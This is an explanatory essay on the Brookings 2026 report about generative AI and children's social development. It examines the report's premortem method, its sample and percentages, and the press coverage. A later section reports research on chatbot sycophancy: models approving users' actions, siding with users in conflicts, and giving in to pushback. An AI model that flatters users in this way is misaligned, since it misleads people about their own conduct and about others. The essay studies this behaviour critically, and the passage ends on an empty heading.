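# The Brookings report of January 2026 on AI and children's social development

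## The report and its finding on social development

*A New Direction for Students in an AI World: Prosper, Prepare, Protect* is a report on generative AI and schoolchildren that the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published on January 14, 2026. Its main conclusion is that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow the benefits. One of the six risks its authors describe is that AI can hinder children's social development, including how they learn to manage their feelings, get on with other people and recover from setbacks.

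Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. A chatbot is generative AI that people use through conversation, such as ChatGPT. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, whether or not its maker intended that. In their slides for *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues include all of these in their study, along with tutoring systems, planning tools for teachers and aids for students with disabilities. They limit the study to people under 18.

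### The task force and the premortem

Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report. Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education, the part of Brookings that studies schooling around the world, and leads the task force behind the report, according to Brookings' profile *Rebecca Winthrop*. Karim was a student at the University of Virginia when she and Winthrop presented the findings at Brookings' launch event (2026).

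Brookings set up the task force in September 2024, during the U.N. General Assembly meetings in New York. Brookings' page on the Global Task Force on AI in Education lists members from governments, international bodies, teachers' organizations, philanthropy, business, and networks of students and families. In *The world needs a ‘premortem’ on generative AI* (2024), a commentary published that October, Brookings used the smartphone as a precedent, recalling that excitement about the iPhone had overshadowed early worries about distraction and that reports of depression, anxiety and inattentive classes accumulated only later. Brookings did not want to wait another five to ten years to find out how AI was affecting children. In *An AI Premortem*, Mishra (2026), a task force member, expresses a similar regret about focusing on classroom uses of social media in its early years without considering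 its possible effects on mental health. Researchers still disagree about how much harm phones and social media have caused, so the precedent is a reason to study AI early but provides little evidence about AI itself.

In a premortem, a team imagines how a project could fail while there is still time to change it. In the version Brookings describes, the team supposes that it is 2035 and the project has failed. Its members list possible causes, discuss how each might have arisen and sort them into groups. Then they work backward to the present, pick out the most serious risks and decide what to do about them now. The task force began these exercises in December 2024. It spent most of 2025 holding interviews, focus groups and consultations with 505 people in 50 countries and reviewing more than 400 studies. Over the summer it also ran Delphi panels, in which experts answer questions in several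 rounds and see summaries of each other's answers in between.

Because this method asks people to imagine failure, it will produce many possible failures, and their number doesn't show how likely any of them is. Burns and colleagues say they want to start a conversation, not have the definitive word.

### What social and emotional development consists of

Social and emotional development is the growth of a child's ability to manage feelings, understand others, form relationships and recover from setbacks. Many American schools teach parts of it as "social and emotional learning". CASEL, an organization that promotes such teaching, defines this learning as developing skills to manage emotions, show empathy, build relationships and make responsible decisions (paraphrased in Education Week, 2025).

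Social skills depend on more basic capacities. Brookings' recommendations brief for *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026) names self-control, working memory, selective attention and cognitive flexibility, which is roughly the ability to switch between ways of looking at something. Children develop these capacities from birth until early adulthood and improve them with practice. A child who cannot hold back a first reaction, for example, will struggle to hear out a complaint, and a child who cannot switch viewpoints will not see why a friend is upset.

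Most of the practice is unplanned. A teacher hands back an essay covered in corrections, and the student sulks for an evening, then reads the comments and writes a better draft. Two children argue over the rules of a game and have to agree on something or stop playing. A joke hurts a friend, who stops speaking to the joker until an apology comes, and both learn roughly what the friendship can withstand. Each episode involves another person with their own wishes, who may object or walk away. The discomfort gives the child a reason to try something different next time.

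Adults can also plan activities that give children this practice. Brookings suggests that young children take turns reading aloud while a partner listens without interrupting and then asks a question. Older students can hold debates and switch sides midway. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, says people have learned throughout history by observing, playing, imitating and interacting with peers and adults, and these exercises fit that account.

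Winthrop especially emphasizes the ability to take criticism. In *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*, an interview with Vilcarino (2026), Winthrop placed feedback "at the core of the teaching and learning process". If so, students who cannot bear to be told that an answer is wrong will have trouble learning subjects such as mathematics, as well as trouble with friendships.

### Three premises

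The first of the report's three premises is that feelings and schoolwork are connected. The fullest short statement of this premise is in the official Chinese summary, Brookings' *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), which says that cognitive, social and emotional abilities grow together and strengthen one another. Language and self-control make social interaction possible. Control over one's emotions affects attention and persistence, and relationships give a child a motive to learn. Brookings bases this view on decades of developmental research, including the work of the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, and it is not controversial. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, from the Stanford University research initiative SCALE, describes the influence of social and emotional competencies as consistently demonstrated by research.

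The premise that social development affects learning is why a fourteen-year-old's late-night conversation with an AI companion belongs in a report on education. If the conversation changes how she takes criticism, it may change what she learns in class the next morning. General research on child development cannot establish whether it does, or by how much.

The second premise is that schools have social as well as academic purposes. Brookings argues that children learn at school to take another person's point of view, work together and settle differences, and gain the skills to live in a diverse society. Schools also prepare them for work and civic life, and look after them while their parents earn a living. Brookings notes in its recommendations that in nearly every country, school is one of the most common places for children to meet people in person from outside their family and neighborhood.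 A tool could therefore raise test scores and still do harm if it reduced that contact.

The third premise is that adopting technology is not in itself progress. Brookings disputes the common argument that schools without the newest tools leave their students behind, and points to decades of investment with mixed results at best. Its most striking example is a 2024 working paper by the economists Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper on 2.5 million fifteen-year-olds in 82 countries. According to Brookings, the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2000 and 2018 significantly lowered scores in mathematics, reading and science, and weakened students' social relationships and sense of belonging. The paper is about mobile internet, so it is not evidence about chatbots, but it weakens the assumption that a technology teenagers take up eagerly must be good for their social lives.

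### The exact finding

Burns and colleagues list six risks: AI can undermine students' cognitive development, impede their social and emotional development, degrade trust in education, threaten students' safety, erode their autonomy and agency through dependence, and deepen inequality. They regard the risks as different in nature from the benefits, because the risks affect abilities that a child needs to benefit from AI at all.

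The second risk, in their exact words, is that "AI can impede students' social and emotional development." Under it they place five headings:

- exacerbating mental health concerns
- artificial and addictive intimacy, where artificial intimacy means a feeling of closeness to a program that imitates empathy
- reshaping the social fabric of learning, that is, the relations among students, teachers and classmates
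- emotional manipulation, in which software plays on a child's feelings
- increased loneliness

The report has no separate heading for handling disagreement. Its summary of this risk comes closest to the topic in a sentence quoted in *Brookings AI Study Part III*, a guide for teachers from AVID Open Access. According to that sentence, the people questioned for the report fear that AI "is undermining students' emotional well-being", including their ability to build relationships, recover from setbacks and stay mentally healthy.

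The report presents its own finding as a possibility, using the words "can impede". It uses "is undermining", which describes something already under way, to report what participants fear. Much of the press coverage missed this distinction.

National Public Radio's story, which ran as Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says*, nearly kept the report's qualification, introducing the words "is undermining" as a deep concern in people's responses. The education news site The 74, in an article that also appeared as Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education*, used "can impede" in a heading but stated near the top, without qualification, that AI undermines young people's foundational development. Tech Brew's *AI can't be your tutor* (2026) kept "can" but replaced "impede" with "arrest", which means stopping social and emotional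 development rather than slowing it.

The boldest headline was Futurism's *New Study Finds AI in Schools Is Undermining Kids’ Social and Intellectual Development*, which presents the participants' worry as a finding of the study. A caption under the article's illustration goes further, describing children as becoming "dumber and meaner" after using AI at school. Showing that would require measuring children's behavior before and after they used AI, ideally alongside similar children who did not use it. The task force made no such comparison.

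Brookings deserves some of the blame for the stronger wording, since a journalist could find support for it in Brookings' own publications. Its page for the report says the risks "undermine children's foundational development", without "can", and its task force page refers to damage that AI has already caused. A Brookings commentary, *AI's future for students is in our hands*, describes AI companions as "hindering social skill development", also without qualification. The Chinese summary is stronger than the English recommendations brief. The brief says the "potential risks" to students overshadow the benefits, while the corresponding Chinese sentence says AI's effects on students clearly do more harm than good. The more careful wording is still the one that matches the report's method.

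The claim that children are not learning from chatbots how to deal with "difficult situations" also comes from Futurism, whose article uses the phrase to paraphrase the study. The article connects the problem to chatbots' constant availability and to sycophancy, their tendency to agree with or flatter users when that is unwarranted. The closest quotations from the study are the worry about recovering from setbacks and an expert panelist's remark that relationships require "negotiation, patience, and the ability to sit with discomfort." The claim therefore has a basis in the study, because participants feared this and one expert argued it, but nobody tested how children who use chatbots behave in a quarrel.

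### In school and out of it

The words "in schools" in Futurism's headline may mislead more than the verb. The report covers children's use of AI wherever it happens, and a good part of the social worry is about use at home. Burns and colleagues quote a member of the steering committee as saying, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." Roytburg (2026), in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*, relays the finding that students use AI even more outside school than inside it. The teachers' guide from AVID Open Access notes that children generally turn to chatbots for friendship or emotional support outside school, and Winthrop told Vilcarino much the same about AI companions.

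Winthrop distinguishes between narrow and wide use of AI. Narrow use is a limited task with checked content, usually under a teacher's guidance, such as asking an interactive textbook to explain a paragraph in another way. Wide use is open-ended conversation with a general chatbot or a companion. The authors associate the benefits mainly with narrow use and the risks mainly with wide use. Wide use overlaps a good deal with use outside school, but the two are not the same, since a student can open a general chatbot during a lesson.

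### How many children use generative AI

Generative AI has become ordinary for teenagers in the countries with survey data. Burns and colleagues assembled these figures:

| Country | Ages | Finding | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 9–17 | 58% have used ChatGPT | 2024 |
| Australia | 14–17 | 94% have used a generative AI tool | 2025 |
| Singapore | 13–17 | 80% use generative AI at least once a week | 2024 |
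| South Korea | 13–19 | 95% have used ChatGPT | 2024 |
| Taiwan | Junior and senior high school | 58% use AI at least once a week | 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 13–18 | 67% have used generative AI | 2025 |
| United States | 13–17 | 91% have used generative AI in their personal life | 2025 |

The table can't be used to rank countries because the surveys measured different things. Argentina and Taiwan are both listed at 58%, but the Argentine survey included nine-year-olds and counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, while the Taiwanese survey counted secondary school students who used AI weekly. The table also leaves out most of the world, including every country in Africa.

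American figures published in 2026 are similarly high. In January, Vilcarino cited a study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which 86% of students had used AI during the 2024–25 school year. In surveys by the College Board, which runs the SAT, 69% of high school students said they regularly used AI tools to find information and 54% used them to answer questions.

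Students' use of AI for homework was still growing at the end of 2025, according to data from the research organization RAND that Education Week (2026) reported in March. Between February and December 2025, the share of middle school students concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68%, and among high school students it rose from 55% to 65%. Heather Schwartz of RAND cautioned that thinking AI does harm "isn't proof" that it does, but added that a handful of studies now suggest that AI works as a crutch. The same caution applies to the worries about social development that the Brookings team collected.

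Schoolwork seems to account for much of this use, at least of ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues include a chart showing that ChatGPT use falls during the summer, which is hard to explain if most young users come to it for company. Use of companion apps may well vary differently over the year. None of the general figures distinguishes a child who once asked a chatbot about volcanoes from one who confides in it every night.

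## Who was asked and what they said

Figures on how many children use chatbots don't show how that use affects them. Brookings acknowledges in its summary that rigorous studies following students over time are still scarce. Because the field is so young, its team focused on the experience of children and the adults around them, so most of the new evidence in the report is testimony. The team gathered it during 2025, when people were describing that year's chatbots, and Brookings expected some of the information to be out of date by publication.

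### The parts of the study

In its slides, Brookings lists five parts:

| Part | Who or what | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Students, parents and educators | 226 |
| Focus groups | Experts | 71 |
| Consultations | "Stakeholders" | 232 |
| Delphi panels | Education leaders and AI specialists | 21 |
| Literature review | Articles and studies | Over 400 |

Brookings doesn't break down the 226 interviewees by role in its slides, but one chart in them covers 117 teachers, 68 students and 41 parents, which also adds up to 226. If these are the same people, just over half of the interviewees were teachers and fewer than a third were students.

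The slides mention focus groups only with experts, but in AI for Education's webinar *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners*, Winthrop spoke of focus groups with students, parents and teachers. Some of the "interviews" may therefore have been group discussions led by a researcher, in which people respond to one another as well as to the questions. This could affect what people disclosed about private subjects. A fifteen-year-old might tell one interviewer about a nightly conversation with an AI companion but not mention it in front of classmates.

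The consultations are the largest part, but Brookings doesn't specify whether a consultation was a long private conversation or a few comments at a meeting. On its task force page, Brookings mentions policy leaders, technology developers, funders and researchers among the people it heard from, and many of them probably took part in these consultations.

The four groups of people add up to 550, but Brookings gives the total as 505 and does not explain the difference in its slides or summary. Some people may have taken part more than once, but even if all 21 Delphi panelists also joined another part, there would still have to be 24 repeat appearances among the interviews, focus groups and consultations. The slides give 505 "participations", which would normally mean counting every appearance, while the summary gives 505 respondents. A slip is also possible, since 505 and 550 contain the same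 digits. The discrepancy is minor because the findings don't depend on the total.

The participants were spread over 50 countries, an average of about ten per country, with fewer than 1.5 interviewed students in each. Samples this small let Brookings show that a worry turns up in many places, but not compare Kenya with Canada or say whether children in one school system are coping better than those in another.

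*What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* (fitzyhistory, 2026), a newsletter post, describes an internal Brookings survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India. Only 3% of them did not use AI. The survey is larger than any of the four groups, so Brookings must have counted these teachers separately. The published answers are about teachers' own use of AI, so they are poor evidence about children's feelings. But if the interviewed teachers were similar, the answers suggest that those who worry about AI are familiar with it.

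The 400 "articles and studies" in the literature review are a mix of sources, not 400 experiments. The notes to the summary include a TechCrunch news story, a blog post and an email newsletter, as well as UNESCO publications and an economics working paper. This mix is normal in a policy report. In a systematic review, researchers decide beforehand where to search and what to exclude, and they grade the quality of each study. William Penuel, who reviewed the Brookings report for the National Education Policy Center, found that it does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type.

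### How a Delphi panel works

The experts on a Delphi panel answer anonymously, as AVID Open Access notes, and the aim is to form a consensus.

In a typical Delphi study, the organizers start with an open question, such as what could go wrong if children turn to chatbots for company. They merge the answers into a list of statements for the panelists to rate, perhaps from 1 to 9 for likelihood. In the next round, every panelist sees the group's middle rating and how widely the ratings varied, often with the reasons people gave for very high or low ones. Someone who answered 3 when the middle rating was 7 can move closer to 7, or stay at 3 and explain why. The rounds continue until the ratings settle or the organizers reach a limit they set in advance.

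The main attraction is anonymity, because a junior researcher can contradict a minister without embarrassment and nobody can sway the group by talking longest. But people may move toward the middle rating just because it is in the middle, so some of the final agreement can come from the procedure itself. Experts who have all read the same studies and newspapers may also agree and be wrong.

Brookings doesn't state in its slides how many rounds its panels went through, which statements the 21 panelists rated, or how much agreement it required. The phrase "forecasting panel" appears on BOLD's *GUEST PODCAST*, an episode page for an interview with Winthrop, and it fits if the panelists were judging where AI in education is heading. Their consensus would then be an informed guess that nobody can check yet.

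### Finding people and asking them questions

Brookings does not explain in its slides, summary or task force page how it found the people it interviewed. Some may have responded to the October 2024 commentary announcing the project, which invited readers and their organizations to email their insights. Others may have come through the Center for Universal Education's partners in more than 70 countries. Either route would favor people who already had views on AI in education over, for example, parents who had never thought about chatbots.

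Such recruitment is common in early research on a new subject, and some researchers state it openly. In CRPE's *Gap Analysis Brief 2026* (2026), another study of AI in education, the researchers call their work exploratory and say they found participants by snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others. They also chose people for their knowledge of AI in education. So readers of that brief know not to treat a percentage of participants as an estimate for the public.

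Brookings' slides and summary don't include the interview questions either. Brookings does publish the team's research questions, which cover what risks generative AI poses to students, how to reduce them and how to harness the benefits. The premortem also influenced the conversations, but it is unclear whether interviewees had to imagine a failed future themselves or simply talked about AI in their lives.

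Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success*, a commentary on the method, makes a partly psychological case for starting from failure. People tend to give answers they think others will approve of, and teachers with doubts about new technology may keep them private because enthusiasm for it is common in education. Once everyone has assumed that the project failed, nobody can dismiss a concern by saying it could never happen. This advantage may have brought out worries that an ordinary interview would have missed.

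The commentary lists several difficulties with premortems, but most are reasons why people might see too little danger, such as a fondness for new devices and the optimism of educators. Premortems seem at least as likely to make people see too much danger, a drawback Brookings doesn't discuss. Any tally of harms against benefits from these conversations would therefore partly reflect how the team framed its questions.

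Among the difficulties it lists, Brookings notes that people fill gaps in their understanding with past experience, and so expect new problems to resemble earlier ones. This bears directly on social development, because parents and teachers had just been through a decade of argument about phones, social media and loneliness. They had an answer ready when asked how AI might harm children. They may be right, but the worry could have come from those earlier technologies rather than from anything they had seen a chatbot do.

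Some participants spoke positively about AI. One student said it let learners in their country catch up with those elsewhere, and a teacher called it "my favorite colleague."

### From conversations to percentages

Researchers turn interviews into numbers by coding them, which means attaching a label such as "cognitive harm" or "safety" to each relevant passage and counting the labels. In the AI for Education webinar, Winthrop recalled that the team took a long time to make sense of the material. As a safeguard, two people commonly code the same transcripts separately and report how often they agree, but Brookings gives no such figure in its slides.

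It would help to know how often the coders agreed, because the report's risks overlap. In the slides, a parent's fear that a son might come to confide in AI illustrates the risk to social and emotional development, but "trust of AI over humans" is a heading under loss of trust, and dependence on AI is a third risk. If a student said, "I ask it before I ask anyone," one coder could reasonably file this under dependence and another under emotional harm. With small groups, a few such choices would noticeably change the percentages.

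The chart compares the risks that teachers, experts, students and parents named. fitzyhistory gives its values for cognitive harm and safety, and the article from The 74 reprinted by Piedmont Exedra gives figures for emotional harm. The table below adds, in parentheses, how many people each percentage would represent if it were a share of people. Dashes mark values missing from both accounts.

| Group | People | Cognitive harm | Emotional harm | Safety |
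|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 65% (44) | 7% (5) | – |
| Parents | 41 | 46% (19) | – | 3% (no whole number fits) |
| Teachers | 117 | 44% (51 or 52) | Nearly 20% (about 22) | 6% (7) |
| Experts | 72 | 18% (13) | – | 27% (no whole number fits) |

The groups are small enough that a few people can change a result. A commenter on the fitzyhistory post who had read the entire report warned that some of its graphics rest on very small samples. The chart includes 72 experts, but the focus groups had 71, and Brookings doesn't explain the difference. The chart doesn't seem to include the consultations, which were the largest part of the study.

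Two of the percentages, 27% for experts and 3% for parents, cannot be shares of people. Nineteen of the 72 experts would be 26% and twenty would be 28%. One of the 41 parents would be 2% and two would be 5%.

The percentages are most likely shares of coded responses. If parents raised 66 concerns and two were about safety, the chart would show 3%. The report counts this way elsewhere, since fitzyhistory cites its finding that 78% of "teacher responses" were about using AI for productivity. The totals also support this reading. The known figures for teachers (44% cognitive harm, nearly 20% emotional harm, 16% loss of trust and 6% safety) add up to roughly 85%, which leaves room for other risks within 100%. By contrast, in the survey of 303 teachers, where each person could choose several descriptions of their AI use, the shares add up to 139%. Some people in the chart may also never have answered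 the question, which would make the true bases smaller than the printed ones.

The distinction affects how to read the chart's largest contrast, in which cognitive harm accounts for 65% of responses from students and only 18% from experts. fitzyhistory concludes from the students' figure that "the problem is bigger than the adults realize." But if each of the 72 experts named five risks, including cognitive harm, it would make up 72 of 360 responses, or 20%, even though every expert was worried about it. A student who mentioned only cognitive harm would add nothing to the other categories. The experts' low figure may therefore reflect longer lists, and it doesn't show that they think cognitive harm is unimportant.

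The finding that students worry about their own thinking is nevertheless fairly secure, because it doesn't depend on the chart alone. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, Winthrop said the students' main concern was that AI was making them "dumber". Some told the team that they could no longer start homework without it. Winthrop also cited a survey by the British charity Comic Relief in which young adults worried more about losing the ability to think well than about losing jobs to AI.

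### Why so few students mentioned emotional harm

According to The 74, nearly one in five teachers worried about AI's influence on student well-being, while only 7% of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. If these are shares of people, that is about 22 of 117 teachers and five of 68 students.

With only five students out of 68, the true share could be anywhere between about 3% and 16% by chance alone, even if the 68 had been a random sample of all students. They probably were not, so the real uncertainty is larger, and no formula can give its size. If the 7% is a share of responses rather than of students, the number of students is uncertain too. For example, if ten students mentioned emotional harm and the group raised 140 concerns altogether, that would be 7% of responses but 15% of students, which is much closer to the teachers' figure.

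Burns and colleagues offer two explanations, which they consider equally possible. Few students may be emotionally dependent on chatbots, or students may lack "the self-reflective capacity" to recognize an unhealthy dependence and its effects on them.

The second explanation is plausible for some children, but it needs independent support because it would fit any low number of students reporting emotional harm. Even if none had mentioned it, one could say that they were all unaware of it. The same students were also quick to notice harm to their thinking, so they don't lack self-knowledge in general. A defender of the second explanation could answer that intellectual dependence is easier to spot, because a student who has relied on AI for months discovers it when taking an exam without a chatbot, while someone who has stopped telling friends about bad days gets no such clear sign.

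There are also more ordinary explanations. In a conversation about AI and education, students will think first of homework. Some may have been embarrassed to discuss a companion with an adult stranger. Others may enjoy using companions and see no harm to report.

When asked directly, people report AI companionship much more often than harm. Michigan Public cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 42% of students said that they, or someone they knew, had used AI for companionship. This is consistent with the 7%, because someone can use a companion without being harmed by it. Including "someone they knew" also raises the figure, since if everyone in a class of 25 knows that one student has a companion, all 25 could answer yes.

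To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need information that doesn't depend on a student's insight. They could ask about specific behavior, such as whether the student has tried to cut down and failed, or has stayed up past midnight talking to a chatbot. With permission, they could compare the answers with usage records, and separately ask a parent and a close friend whether the student had withdrawn from people. They could also ask students to go a week without the chatbot and record their mood each day.

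If few students are affected, these sources should identify only a few, mostly the same ones who report a problem themselves. If students cannot see their own dependence, a sizable group should report no problem while their records and friends suggest otherwise. In a group of 68, the first explanation might mean finding five students in difficulty, all of whom had said so, and the second might mean finding twenty, of whom fifteen had said nothing. Both explanations could be partly true, perhaps with older students more aware than younger ones.

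### Testimony, frequency and cause

Interviews are good at uncovering things a survey designer would not think to ask about. In the webinar, Winthrop described a high school student whose school had banned ChatGPT. The student said the ban made little difference because everyone photographed their homework and gave it to the AI friends in their social media apps. For these students, the companion and the homework helper were the same program. A survey with separate questions about schoolwork and companionship would probably have missed this overlap, which matters for any school that hopes to allow one use and prevent the other.

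Measuring how common the practice is would take a different kind of study. Researchers would have to define a population, such as all secondary school students in one country, and choose people from it at random, so that students with nothing to report were as likely to take part as students with a story. Adding more volunteers would not solve the problem if they also came forward because AI worried them.

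ProFuturo's *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation*, an article on the report, similarly describes the method as meant to map possible trajectories, not to measure immediate impact. Burns and colleagues do not always keep to this purpose. They describe a "flywheel" in which dependence on AI weakens a student's skills, weaker skills increase dependence, and the effect spreads from schoolwork into personal life. In a passage quoted in Mutantfrog's *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, they write that parents and teachers "confirm that this phenomenon has already materialized." As evidence, they say that students reportedly use AI for "everything", including relationships, advice and mental health.

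Parents and teachers can readily see that a child uses AI for many things, but wide use alone doesn't confirm the flywheel, which is a claim about cause and effect over time. Students whose skills were already weak might rely on AI more, and a general fall in reading might have started during the pandemic school closures, before ChatGPT existed. Confirming the flywheel would require measuring the same students' skills and AI use several times to see whether heavier use comes before the decline.

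The same difficulty arises with friendships. A teacher may notice that a girl who talks to an AI companion every evening has stopped sitting with anyone at lunch. The companion may have drawn her away from her friends, or she may have lost them first and gone looking for company. Even an accurate description from the teacher could fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what she was like before she had the companion, or run an experiment that randomly assigned which students used one.

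## Agreeable chatbots and learning to handle conflict

Researchers have run randomized experiments on what happens when a chatbot takes its user's side in a quarrel, which is one part of the worry about friendships. The participants were adults, whereas Brookings is concerned about children who are still learning how to handle conflict.

The argument about children is that chatbots tend to side with a child who complains about someone, because companies train them toward answers that users like. The child would then get less practice at being contradicted, compromising and making up, and would eventually find it harder to bear disagreement and criticism from people. Researchers know much more about how often chatbots agree with their users than about how this affects children's practice with conflict or their tolerance of it.

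### A complaint about the dishes

In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, Winthrop gave the example of a child who complains to a chatbot about having to wash the dishes and adds, "I hate my parents." Winthrop predicts the chatbot will answer, "You're right. You're misunderstood," then apologize and say it understands. A friend would answer, "Dude, I wash the dishes all the time in my house," and say this is normal.

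The friend points out that other children wash dishes too, which the child may not have considered. The friend also contradicts the child with little risk to either of them. The child can argue, laugh or sulk, but will probably see the friend again the next day, and so learns that people can disagree with you and still like you. The chatbot's answer adds no new fact and either leaves the child's opinion of the parents unchanged or makes it worse.

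Winthrop's imaginary chatbot acknowledges that the child is upset by saying "I'm so sorry," but by saying "You're right" it also accepts the child's judgment of parents who aren't there to respond. A good listener can sympathize without taking sides, for instance by agreeing that chores are boring and then asking who does the cooking. Many friends would also have agreed with the child and said their own parents are just as bad, but the example works as long as friends disagree more often than chatbots do.

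One of the Delphi panelists, quoted in Fortune (2026), made the related argument that people learn empathy "not when we are perfectly understood, but when we misunderstand and recover." Suppose a boy takes a friend's silence for anger and snaps at him, then finds out that the friend's dog has died. He has to apologize, and he learns that silence can mean grief. A chatbot has no troubles of its own that could affect its answers, so he can't make this mistake with it, and he can feel understood without having to understand anyone.

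According to this argument, children develop empathy by recovering from misunderstandings, so a chatbot would interfere only if it replaced those experiences. A boy who talks to one for twenty minutes and spends the rest of the day with other children still has plenty of misunderstandings to recover from.

Winthrop applies the argument to schoolwork. In the interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she described students who have learned from chatbots to think that everything they do is great, and who are shocked when a teacher criticizes poor work. She worries about children losing the "emotional muscle to take critical feedback."

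The comparisons to a muscle and a shock suggest different harms. A muscle weakens, or never develops, without exercise, so the harm would be a missing skill. A shock depends on what someone expected, so the harm would be a raised expectation of praise. Expectations can change within weeks, even in an adult who learned to take criticism long ago, so short experiments with adults can test for this second harm. They reveal little about the first, because a failure to develop the skill would appear only in young people, and probably over years.

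### Why training on approval produces agreement

To build a chatbot, a company starts with a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and adjusts it based on people's opinions of its answers. In a common version of this process, raters pick the better of two answers to the same message. The company trains a second program to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that program.

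Suppose two answers to the complaint about the dishes are equally clear and polite, but raters pick the one that agrees with the child 55 times out of 100. The second program will learn to score agreement slightly higher. After many rounds of adjustment toward higher scores, the chatbot can end up agreeing much more often than any rater would have wanted. Training on approval can produce this behavior even if the company doesn't intend it, though Michigan Public describes chatbots as designed to reinforce their users' beliefs.

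The explanation depends on people preferring agreement, and several experiments suggest they do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In two of the three experiments, participants who got agreement were also 13% more inclined to use the same chatbot again. The researchers think that training on users' satisfaction has probably already pushed chatbots toward appeasing users, and that companies have little reason to reverse this because agreement brings users back.

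Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 American adults try three unlabeled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. The agreeing chatbot was the one that 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

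People don't seem to enjoy every kind of flattery, however. *The Social Sycophancy Scale (2026)* describes a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to its users. It separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning) and excitement. Participants easily told very sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. Their average ratings of the two differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This statistic is called Cohen's d, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. People liked a chatbot more when it seemed excited and less when it seemed to fawn, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to how much they liked it.

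Agreement may therefore please people mainly when they don't recognize it as uncritical. Consistent with this, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the agreeing chatbot with words such as "objective," "fair" and "honest," and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving one. A child who thinks of a computer as neutral could easily make the same mistake.

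### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models between March and August 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. They gave each model 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Another language model sorted the replies by whether they explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The main measure, the action endorsement rate, is the share of approving replies among those that clearly approved or disapproved. It leaves out neutral replies and those that simply answered the question.

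The human advisers approved 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher on average. They seem to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%, because their chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. But the typical model gave a clear verdict in only 885 cases, so this doesn't mean it approved of nearly everything. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and these may be blunter than a person's own friends, so the gap between a chatbot and the friend in Winthrop's example could be smaller.

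Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer. The models said the writer was not in the wrong 51% of the time. Random guessing would give about the same result, so this figure alone doesn't establish a bias toward the user, but it does show that the models often sided with people whom readers had blamed. On average, the models approved of the actions in 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behavior, such as lying or forging a signature.

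Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides more recent figures from one million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, in March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, Anthropic found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. About 12% of these, or roughly 4,500, were mainly about relationships. An automatic grader rated Claude sycophantic in 9% of all the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%.

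In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also sometimes helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness, at their request. Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, who counted all explicit approval, including approval that a user deserved. Anthropic measured excessive agreement, using a version of Claude as the grader, and its staff checked only a small subset of the grader's decisions by hand.

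Claude was also sycophantic more often when people pushed back against what it said, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. People pushed back more about relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. But this difference explains little of the 25% rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. If pushback were all that mattered, that rate would be about 11%. Anthropic thinks that hearing one side of a story also makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

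A chatbot that gives in to pushback could teach children that they can get agreement by objecting. A girl who complains to a chatbot about a friend may get a balanced answer at first, object to it, and then get the agreement she wanted. If she pressed her friend in the same way, she would probably start another argument.

Anthropic used these findings to write practice scenarios for training its next models. It then tested the models on conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. These conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the everyday rate may not have fallen from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also changed other things between the two models and can't say how much the new training contributed. Still, the improvement is evidence that chatbots can be made less sycophantic.

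None of these measurements is specific to children. They cover a mixed population of users, and Anthropic warns that Claude's users are not representative even of that population. But some teenagers do take personal matters to chatbots. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey by Common Sense Media, an organization that studies children's media use, in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations." Ibrahim and colleagues cite a figure of 12% for American teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support. The figures may differ partly because a serious conversation can be about something other than one's feelings.

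### Experiments on making up after a conflict

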